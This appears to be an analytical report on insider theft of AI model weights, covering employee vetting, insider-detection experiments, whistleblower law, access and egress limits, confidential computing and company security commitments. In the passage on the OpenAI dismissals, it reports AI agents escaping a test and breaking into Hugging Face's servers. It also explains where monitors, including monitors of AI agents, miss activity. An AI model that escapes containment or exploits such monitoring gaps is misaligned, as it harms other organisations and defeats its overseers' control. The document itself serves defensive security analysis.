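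The main objection is that clearances normally go only to American citizens, and many of the people who do this work are not citizens. Companies would have to seek exemptions or keep foreign staff out of important research. The government could even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also argue that the controls would harm national security. In a paper for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Simon (2026) makes the same argument about excluding Chinese students and researchers, and favours strict safeguards in a few clearly defined areas and openness elsewhere.

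Soghoian's objection is weaker for model weights than for mathematics, because a foreign company can rediscover a mathematical result but not the exact contents of a file. A clearance rule limited to staff who can copy the weights would also affect far fewer people than one covering a whole field of research. Some foreign engineers would still lose access to systems they built, and the company would rely on a clearance process that Montes passed.

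## Monitoring employees: detection experiments and practice

In principle, monitoring can catch insiders whom vetting misses, because it tracks how people use their access after they join. Its record in the court cases is mixed. TSMC noticed unusual access to its files, but Google took 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads. OpenAI learned of a hidden recorder only when staff came across it, and prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding it.

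### From log to alert

Monitoring starts with software on work computers and servers that logs events such as logins, opened files, emails, print jobs and uploads. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a company whose 5,500 or so employees each generated about 1,000 records a day.

The system then estimates what is normal, and can compare someone's day with that person's earlier days, with the days of colleagues in similar jobs, or with everyone's. Senator and colleagues tried all three on more than 100 measures, such as the number of files copied to removable drives, and found that comparing people with their own past worked best.

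Finally, the system scores how unusual each event, day or person is, and an analyst reviews the highest scores. The analyst has to find out whether a new project or a deadline explains the activity before going to a manager or opening an investigation.

Analysts have limited time to investigate alerts, which limits what monitoring can achieve. A large company might log 10 million events a day, so a system that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's own detector.

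A company can generate alerts without a model of normal behaviour by planting decoys, such as fake files that honest staff have little reason to open, and counting how often each person accesses one. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models mathematically how much evidence a company should collect before accusing anyone, which depends on how the company weighs a theft against a false accusation. Requiring more evidence protects honest staff if nothing else changes, but that advantage can disappear if the company adds decoys or watches for longer to catch the same share of thieves.

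### Tests on simulated employees

Companies rarely share their logs, so most researchers test detectors on synthetic data from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that also collects insider cases. One widely used version covers 18 months of activity by 1,000 invented employees, 70 of whom are malicious insiders. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 32.8 million activities in it, of which 7,316 are malicious.

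Detectors do well on this data. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 for four detectors on a later version of it. (F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The same detectors scored 0.69 to 0.82 on the paper's own simulation, in which language models played the staff of three 20-person organisations. When the detectors were trained on CERT's data and tested on the simulated data, three of the four flagged everything.

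Five security experts rated the realism of CERT's logs at 1.78 out of 5 and that of the new logs at 4.20. Yu and colleagues had an interest in their own data looking better. Their data is also simulated, so even the detectors' lower scores may overstate how well the detectors work.

The simulated employees in the CERT dataset are too predictable. Their behaviour is randomly sampled under fixed assumptions, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that real staff behave in far more varied ways. Honest but unusual behaviour causes false alarms, so a dataset with little of it makes a detector look more precise than it would be in an office.

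The data also contain far too many insiders. Seven per cent of the employees are malicious, whereas the earlier estimate for an AI company was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The table applies the base-rate formula to a hypothetical detector that flags 80 per cent of insiders and 5 per cent of honest staff.

| Per 1,000 employees | CERT's data | Company at the top of the estimated range |
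|---|---|---|
| Malicious insiders | 70 | 1 |
| Insiders flagged | 56 | 0.8 on average |
| Honest staff flagged | 47 | 50 |
| Share of flagged people who are insiders | 55% | 1.6% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A researcher could truthfully report that more than half of the people it flagged were guilty, but at a company that bought it, about 1 in 63 flagged employees would be guilty.

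### Language models as detectors

Since 2025 many researchers have used language models to read the logs as text. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used two models in sequence. The first rated every stretch of ten events for 17 warning signs, such as risky use of a USB drive. The second read the ratings in order and labelled each stretch innocent or malicious. The best version found 94.5 per cent of the malicious stretches, and 48.6 per cent of its alerts were correct.

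Those figures are weaker than they look because of the test sample, which came only from the logs of the 99 simulated insiders, around the time of their misconduct. Since 46 per cent of the sample was malicious, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.63. The best version scored 0.64, and its published figures imply that it flagged about 86 per cent of the innocent stretches. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on ordinary activity.

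*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms on CERT's data from about 80 a day to 6 by requiring several kinds of evidence, drawn from behaviour, emails and the order of events. The system still found 81 per cent of the insiders, and 58 per cent of the people it flagged were insiders. The paper mistakenly presents this as a test on real data, but CERT's data are simulated.

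*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company with three problem employees. Among models whose final verdicts were equally accurate, false-alarm rates differed by a factor of about 100. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then used the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the tricked employee.

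A detector's score can also depend on who the employee is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on written descriptions of honest employees' days and scored new days by how badly the model predicted them. The descriptions included each person's place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. When the score counted only what people did, the chance of ranking an insider's malicious day above one of the same person's normal days rose from 68 to 85 per cent. In a real company, where foreign-born staff already face extra suspicion, a detector that reacts to personal details could unintentionally repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative.

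The simulation closest to weight theft is in Canale (2026), *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. The simulation imitates a large cloud provider with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack, including an employee's personal job that loads a production model's checkpoint. Canale mostly judged detection systems by how many attacks they found while raising at most ten false alarms a day.

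A language model that reviewed the alerts dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks it reviewed. A complete system, in which fixed rules limited what the model could dismiss, found 61 per cent of attacks. It found 17 per cent of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within the alarm limit halved. Canale also ran the systems on real login records from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where a test team had staged attacks. The systems detected any of the test team's activity within the alarm limit only once.

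### Tests inside real companies

Two field projects used the logs of real employees. Senator and colleagues describe the first, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. In it, an independent team led by CERT wrote scenarios based on known cases and added records of these scenarios to the logs of real people in suitable jobs.

The best detector ranked a malicious day above an ordinary one up to 97.9 per cent of the time. Malicious days were 65 times as common among the 50 days ranked most suspicious as they were overall. Only 0.08 per cent of all days were malicious, so that amounts to two or three of the 50. An analyst would have had to investigate nearly 20 innocent days for each malicious one, which is a manageable workload.

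Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, continued the project over 16 months, with 54 inserted cases. Combining many general detectors worked better than using detectors designed for particular kinds of insider, such as thieves or saboteurs. But the researchers could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because they did not know whether any of the real employees were misbehaving.

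The second project is Google's Facade, which has been running since 2018. It records who has used each document, database table and internal website, and uses meetings, code reviews and management structure to determine whom each employee works with. A neural network learns from a year of ordinary activity which people tend to use which resources. The engineers create examples of suspicious behaviour for it by randomly pairing one employee's background with another's actions. An employee who opens a file that none of the people they work with use gets a high suspicion score.

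To test the monitoring system, 15 Google employees with an interest in security spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four scenarios was about AI research, including source code and model weights. The volunteers looked at material but did not take it out of the company. Analysts auditing the ten most suspicious people each day would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers among more than 100,000 employees. Auditing ten random employees a day would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding even one.

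This is the best public result for a working system, but the system missed 11 or 12 of the 15. Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that an analyst would recognise a volunteer's activity as an attack whenever they audited it. At the strictest setting for single events, the system found four, all from volunteers looking for plans of a new device and none from those looking for AI research.

Facade's more serious limitation for protecting weights is that it cannot detect theft that looks like the thief's everyday work. Its developers say it is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse sensitive files from their own projects, and they rely on other defences for that. Google was already using Facade when Ding began uploading files in 2022, many of them from his own field.

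### What changes at an AI company

An engineer who can copy a model's weights usually has a good reason to access them. Researchers load checkpoints of several terabytes, start long jobs at night and try things nobody has tried before. Such behaviour would stand out at a bank but is routine at an AI lab, so comparing employees with their colleagues or their own past behaviour reveals less.

Evidence from monitoring AI agents supports this. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that does so inside a real company. Analysts judged 49 per cent of its alerts to be false alarms, largely triggered by long but legitimate sessions, such as analysing a large body of code. Another 17 per cent were correct but involved harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers.

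Facade identifies people by their colleagues and meetings. AI agents have neither, and Facade's developers have not yet found a good way to describe them. If engineers hand much of their work to agents, it may also be unclear from the logs whether an employee or an agent chose to open a file.

Kantchelian and colleagues note that other published detectors often wrongly flag around 1 per cent of cases. For a team of 50 engineers working 230 days a year, that rate would produce about 115 false alarms annually, or roughly two a week. Analysts could handle that workload, but by the earlier estimate, such a team would have one malicious insider every 20 to 2,000 years. Analysts would close at least 2,300 innocent alerts for each real one, and after the first few hundred they would probably stop expecting to find anything.

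Monitoring the weight files works better than monitoring the employees. A company knows which programs should read its weights and where copies should go, so it can investigate any other read or transfer without having to define what is normal for each engineer. A simple rule could flag Canale's example of a personal job that loads a production checkpoint. Somebody still has to respond in time, because an alert does not stop a copy. Limits on access and outgoing data can stop one.

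### Colleagues, departures and managers

Some of the most useful warnings come from staff. The Tesla plot failed because an employee reported it, and monitoring Tesla's network would not have caught the recruiter's WhatsApp messages and dinners. In some of the Defense Department thefts, though, colleagues noticed warning signs but did not report them.

Employers can make reporting easier by keeping it confidential and not punishing people who raise an honest concern. Even a sensible response can discourage reporting. An engineer who expected to lose all access in the middle of a project, as Joe Tidy lost his at the BBC, might be tempted to ignore a gang's message instead of reporting it. Reports about colleagues can also produce false positives, because people may find someone suspicious for being foreign, unfriendly or unhappy.

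Employees who steal from their company often do so shortly before leaving, so departures are a good time to look more closely. Goldberg and colleagues cite a CERT finding that two-thirds of known insider schemes developed in less than a month. The review that led xAI to accuse Xuechen Li came soon enough for a lawsuit but would have been too late to recover a model. An AI company therefore has reason to withdraw access to weights on the day someone gives notice, and to collect their devices and check what they copied in the preceding weeks before they leave. These steps don't help against a planted insider who has no plans to resign.

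Better management might prevent some thefts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US government guidance on insiders recommends early contact with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a 2016 study by Moore and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, reported less insider misconduct in organisations whose staff felt better supported. The survey was small, and the effect may run the other way, with trustworthy staff making a workplace easier to run well. Fair treatment could plausibly have prevented a few of the Defense Department thefts that followed a setback at work, but it would do little to dissuade someone who took the job on a state's orders.

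### What monitoring costs

Ten audits a day, the rate in the test of Facade, adds up to 3,650 a year, and nearly all of the people audited would be innocent. To limit the intrusion, Google designed Facade to ignore private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing, and its developers check that it does not single out particular groups of employees. The tool in the DARPA project collected much more, including emails and instant messages. One of its detectors looked for employees who used angry or threatening language while their other activity changed.

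An employee who is furious about a safety decision could trigger that kind of detector, and so could one who starts reading another team's documents to find out whether a product is dangerous. Either employee might be about to steal something, or might be doing what the company should want.

Heavy monitoring can also encourage misconduct. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2021) found that monitored employees broke more workplace rules than others. In an experiment, participants who knew they were being watched were more likely to cheat. The paper attributes this to people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour under surveillance. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a model, but the result suggests that more monitoring may not always reduce wrongdoing.

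Employers in the United States can generally monitor work systems if they tell staff, while employers in Europe must also show that the monitoring is proportionate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages, because the national courts had not properly checked whether he had received advance warning. An AI company with offices in both places may need different monitoring rules for people on the same team.

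### The OpenAI dismissals

After Alfozan's arrest in October 2026, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*) that AI companies needed tighter controls on what staff could access. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information.

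Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company has not said publicly what the information was.

The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes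 OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter as saying OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The company says it needs a high degree of trust in its staff.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers sent and what OpenAI had permitted. The accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to do safety work. Nobody has publicly accused the three of taking weights, acting for a foreign government or selling anything.

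The case shows that, in monitoring logs, a researcher who sends internal findings to an outside safety group can look much like one who sends them to a competitor. They differ in who receives the material, why, and whether the sender had permission, so a company needs clear rules about outside contacts before it improves its detector.

Fear of dismissal could also weaken security. Staff who think raising concerns is risky may not report a colleague's behaviour or an approach from a stranger. An employee who has given up on official channels is a better target for the kind of recruiter RAND warned about, who pretends to share the employee's beliefs.

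### Legal protection for whistleblowers

American law mostly protects people who report to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible violations.

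These laws leave a gap because an AI company can do something dangerous that isn't illegal. California narrowed the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, if an employee who works on critical safety risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the public, a large AI developer may not punish them for it. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. The companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

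None of these laws clearly covers sending material to a private evaluator such as METR, or to a journalist. In a case like the OpenAI dismissals, much would depend on the company's policies and its agreement with the evaluator. A company could avoid some of these disputes by putting in writing which staff may talk to outside evaluators, what they may discuss, and who settles disagreements.

Exit procedures can also silence former employees. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. An agreement covering only trade secrets would have protected OpenAI's technology just as well.

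Keeping weights secret interferes with whistleblowing much less than keeping other company information secret. An employee who wants to warn the public that a model is dangerous may need test results, internal messages or their own testimony, but almost never a copy of the model. A company can therefore investigate every unexplained transfer of weights and still give its staff considerable freedom to talk about risks. Algorithmic insights are harder to separate from safety concerns, because the same conversation can reveal both.

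## Limiting access to weights at AI companies and cloud providers

Limits on access can stop a theft whatever the thief's motive. They also help against outside hackers, who often get in with an employee's stolen login.

### Fewer people with access

A company can start by reducing the number of people who can read the weight files. It finds every copy and moves them to a few storage systems, then revokes all standing read access and grants temporary access only to people whose work requires it. RAND treats gathering the copies as a precondition for many other controls, because a company cannot protect a checkpoint that a researcher left on a forgotten server.

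Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then said it planned to cut about 90 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work.

If one employee in 1,000 would take a bribe, the invented rate used earlier, cutting a team from 50 people to ten lowers the chance that it includes such a person from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But an attacker who learns the ten names knows whom to approach or threaten.

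An AI agent that runs experiments for an engineer may have wider permissions than the engineer, so the list of who can access the weights has to include agents and the people who instruct them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can query each model, retrain it or read its weights. The count should include retired models that are still highly capable, because a company might guard them less carefully.

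### Approval by a second person

Two-person authorisation stops anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. An engineer who needs to copy a checkpoint files a request listing the file, the destination and the reason. A colleague who understands the work reviews and approves it. The system issues a temporary key only after approval, and it records both names. The rule also has to cover changes to the permission system, or a single administrator could switch the rule off.

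At the same invented rate, a team of 50 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including two people who would take a bribe, so a gang that needs two corrupt engineers is about 40 times less likely to find them than a gang that needs one.

This calculation assumes that having one corrupt employee doesn't make a colleague more likely to be corrupt, but insiders often recruit each other. The Coinbase lawsuit alleges that a support agent brought in colleagues, and one of the alleged North Korean cryptocurrency thieves got his employer to hire another. Two-person authorisation would not have stopped the Belfast bank robbers either, because they held two officials' families hostage. Two-person authorisation works best when the approver is on another team and attackers can't predict who will receive the request.

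### Interfaces that return answers instead of files

At a company with hardened interfaces, researchers test a model by sending questions to a program that loads the weights on its own servers and returns only the answers. To retrain the model, they submit data and settings, and the program saves the new weights to protected storage.

RAND advises keeping the code that handles the weights small, with only simple functions and very little outside software. Each extra function is another possible way to get the weights out.

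Some research is hard to do through a restricted interface. Researchers who study a model's internals need the values it calculates at each layer, and they often rewrite their experiments. A company can run the researchers' code on the protected servers and limit how much data comes back, but somebody has to review the code. The engineers who build and repair the interface will always need deeper access than the people who use it, so a well-informed attacker would approach them.

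### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The minimum transfer time is the file size divided by the cap. Companies do not appear to publish their caps, so this example uses assumed values.

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 5.6 terabytes, or 44.8 trillion bits, when stored at two bytes per parameter. Sending it out over an uncapped connection of 10 billion bits a second would take about 75 minutes. Under a cap of 100 million bits a second, it would take just over five days, even if the thief could use the whole allowance.

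Caps this low are practical for a text service because text takes up little space. At about 3,000 bytes a page, 5.6 terabytes would hold nearly two billion pages. Models that produce images or video need a much higher cap.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compressing model weights can shorten the time needed to transfer them out, so a cap on outbound data needs a wide safety margin. Their study assumes the attacker has no physical access to the machines, and a cap would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

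A cap on transfer speed only delays a theft, which gives someone time to notice it. If the security team has a 20 per cent chance each day of spotting the transfer, one that takes 5.2 days would finish unnoticed about 31 per cent of the time. With a cap ten times lower, it would take 52 days and finish unnoticed about once in 100,000 attempts. Slow transfers also make coercion harder, since a gang copying the Belfast robbers would have to hold a family for days.

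A company must still move weights quickly between its own data centres, so it has to exempt some destinations from the cap. An insider who can add a destination to the exemption list can get around the cap. That is a good reason to require a second person to approve every change to the list, and to enforce the cap in hardware that an administrator can't reconfigure remotely.

### Confidential computing

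Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before computing with them. Someone who controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

When the server starts, its chip measures the server's software and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, which is called attestation. A separate key service checks the signature and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the software is an approved version. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the server's administrators cannot read, and only the model's answers leave that area.

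The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities. A company could use it to run its model on a customer's machines without giving the customer a readable copy of the weights, which might have prevented the Mistral leak. Most current work covers models that answer users, but training systems hold equally valuable checkpoints. Gekker and colleagues also report a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and the lack of a common standard for checking that different chips are secure. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services.

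Defenders also cannot simply look inside the protected area after an incident. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat versions of this protection on Intel and AMD chips.

### Locks, guards and disks

Data centres need physical controls however good their software is. At a well-run data centre, guards or locks keep out anyone without authorisation, and the company logs every visit. It keeps the decryption keys on a different system from the disks, so a technician who steals a disk gets only unreadable data. RAND's stricter security levels also ban other devices near the machines that hold the weights.

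RAND also recommends routine, meticulous searches for unauthorised devices. Regular searches of OpenAI's offices might have uncovered a recorder sooner, since investigators reportedly found dozens of earlier recordings.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups controls like these into five security levels, each meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number. The levels are planning benchmarks for security teams, and there is no certification for meeting them.

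| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs for sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces; approval by several people; an insider threat programme |
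| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware-enforced limits on output; confidential computing; isolated storage |
| SL5 | The top states' highest-priority operations | Stricter isolation still |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company that wants protection from its own staff has to reach SL3.

To do so, a company must first meet every requirement of SL1 and SL2. It then keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally managed machines and uses both people and software to monitor every sensitive action. It trains staff to report risks, sets decoys, and expects its suppliers to be as secure as it is. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, with the budget and access to test what an insider could do. It also builds two independent layers of security, assuming an attacker will already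 have got past one of them.

SL3 is meant to protect against an insider with roughly the resources of a criminal syndicate. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service can draw on that state's hackers and equipment, so SL4 is the relevant level. It is the first level to include confidential computing and hardware limits on output. A company at SL3 may be relying on software limits that an administrator with expert help could change.

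### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic has been the most explicit about insiders. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including early egress limits and two-person authorisation for access to weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own grade and differs from RAND's SL3.

On 14 May, shortly before that launch, Anthropic narrowed the promise. Its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. The promise therefore still covered dishonest employees who could not get such access, but no longer covered the engineers a gang would most want to bribe.

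That exclusion was still in place in February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes Anthropic's risk report of that month as saying that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company has since changed its security commitments into public targets, which it calls "no hard commitments", combined with a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also provides for outside reviewers of those reports.

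Other companies published frameworks in 2025 that say less about insiders.

| Company | Whom it says it protects weights against | What it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Malicious people inside or outside the company | How capable an insider its present controls would stop |
| Google | Attackers at RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Insiders, for models that need only SL2 |
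| Meta | Hackers and thieves, with access to the riskiest models limited to a few experts | Measures that are not technically feasible or commercially practical |
| xAI | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | States |
| Microsoft | Criminal groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Security for the most dangerous models, which it says needs further work |
| Amazon | Unauthorised access, with stronger controls for dangerous models | Which insiders it would stop |

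In a 2024 account of its research systems, OpenAI said it required more than one approval for some sensitive access and allowed its research network to connect only to approved internet addresses. Microsoft wrote that its most dangerous future models would probably need physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

The companies make these claims themselves, and none appears to have published an outside test of whether one of its engineers could copy a model. Gekker and colleagues say that regulators and auditors lack practical ways to check whether a company follows AI security standards, including RAND's levels.

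The law does little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. If a company's plan doesn't cover an insider, the company therefore has little duty to stop that person. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, but Meta declined to sign.

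### Cloud providers' administrators

An AI company may have excellent controls over its own staff and still depend on a cloud provider's employees. On an ordinary server, an administrator who fully controls the software underneath the AI company's systems could read anything in memory.

Providers say they have removed much of this power. Amazon says its current servers, built on a design called Nitro, give its employees no way to log in to the underlying machine or read a customer's memory. NCC Group, a security consultancy hired by Amazon, reviewed the architecture and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims. The review covered the design, not how Amazon's staff run the system each day. Microsoft and Google offer customers a way to approve or refuse requests by the provider's engineers to see their data.

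Supervision by a second person can also fail at a cloud provider. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but some escorts lacked the technical knowledge to recognise harmful ones. Microsoft then said it had stopped using engineers in China for that work.

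*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that cloud hosting breaks Anthropic's promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, because its models run on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build competing models. A commenter disputed this based on the policy's wording, but the critic was not persuaded. There is no evidence that any of the three companies has tried to take the weights, and one that did would risk its whole cloud business. Theft by a single technician or administrator is a more realistic danger.

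An AI company can reduce the risk from a cloud provider's staff by keeping its decryption keys outside the provider's control and by using confidential computing. It can also insist on the right to audit who entered the server halls. If the company owned the data centre, it would no longer depend on the provider's staff, but it would have to vet and supervise their replacements itself.

### Anthropic's training delay

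In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). His main reasons were to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. He wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

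This is unusual evidence because companies seldom accept a commercial cost to say that their security is not good enough. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement does not specify which controls Anthropic will add or whether the improved system will cover the insiders its policy had excluded.

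Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators could in principle check security claims that other outsiders can't, but they also add to the number of insiders, so the company has to limit their access to the weights as it does for its staff.

### Audits under the White House accord

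On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to dates for carrying out the accord.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
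|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It mainly covers how AI models behave, not the theft of their weights. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls on what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and on models that break into other systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that auditors will assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could check all of this without testing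 whether an engineer can copy a model's weights.

The companies could still use the January standards to cover access to weights, and a board committee could ask for an insider test. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres host other companies' models, are not signatories.

Audit quality is another concern. In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable because an AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

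### Objections

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive security can delay research, put off talented recruits and leave a company dependent on a few people. For example, if only three people can approve access and all are asleep when a service fails, the company needs an emergency procedure, which an insider could misuse.

The staff time needed depends on how much the company restricts. Suppose 50 engineers each make two requests a day, and a colleague takes ten minutes to check each one. The approvals would take about 17 hours a day, roughly the work of two full-time employees, which is affordable for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Applying the same rule to every document would take far more time without protecting the weights any better. The Anthropic delay may also slow the field less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting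 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives his group's estimate that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Stronger measures, such as special hardware and isolated data centres, are expensive. A company that pays for them gains little if its competitors spend their money on better models instead. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially. They also expect some customers to pay for confidential computing because it protects their own data, which would give companies a commercial reason to install it.

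The most serious doubt is whether any developer can stop a determined state. Gekker and colleagues say that state threats exceed what a company can handle alone, and RAND's most capable category of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. No combination of approvals and caps is guaranteed to stop an attacker that might recruit several insiders, tamper with hardware and wait for years.

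However, even the most capable states can run only a few operations on that scale at once, so controls that force a state to use one protect every company it does not target. Delaying a theft also helps, because open-weight models trail the best public models by about four to eight months. If a theft takes half a year longer, the stolen model may be worth little more than a free open-weight one. Delay protects unreleased models less well, because a state could still use them to advance its own AI research. Companies therefore have the most reason to pay for SL4 or higher to protect unreleased models.
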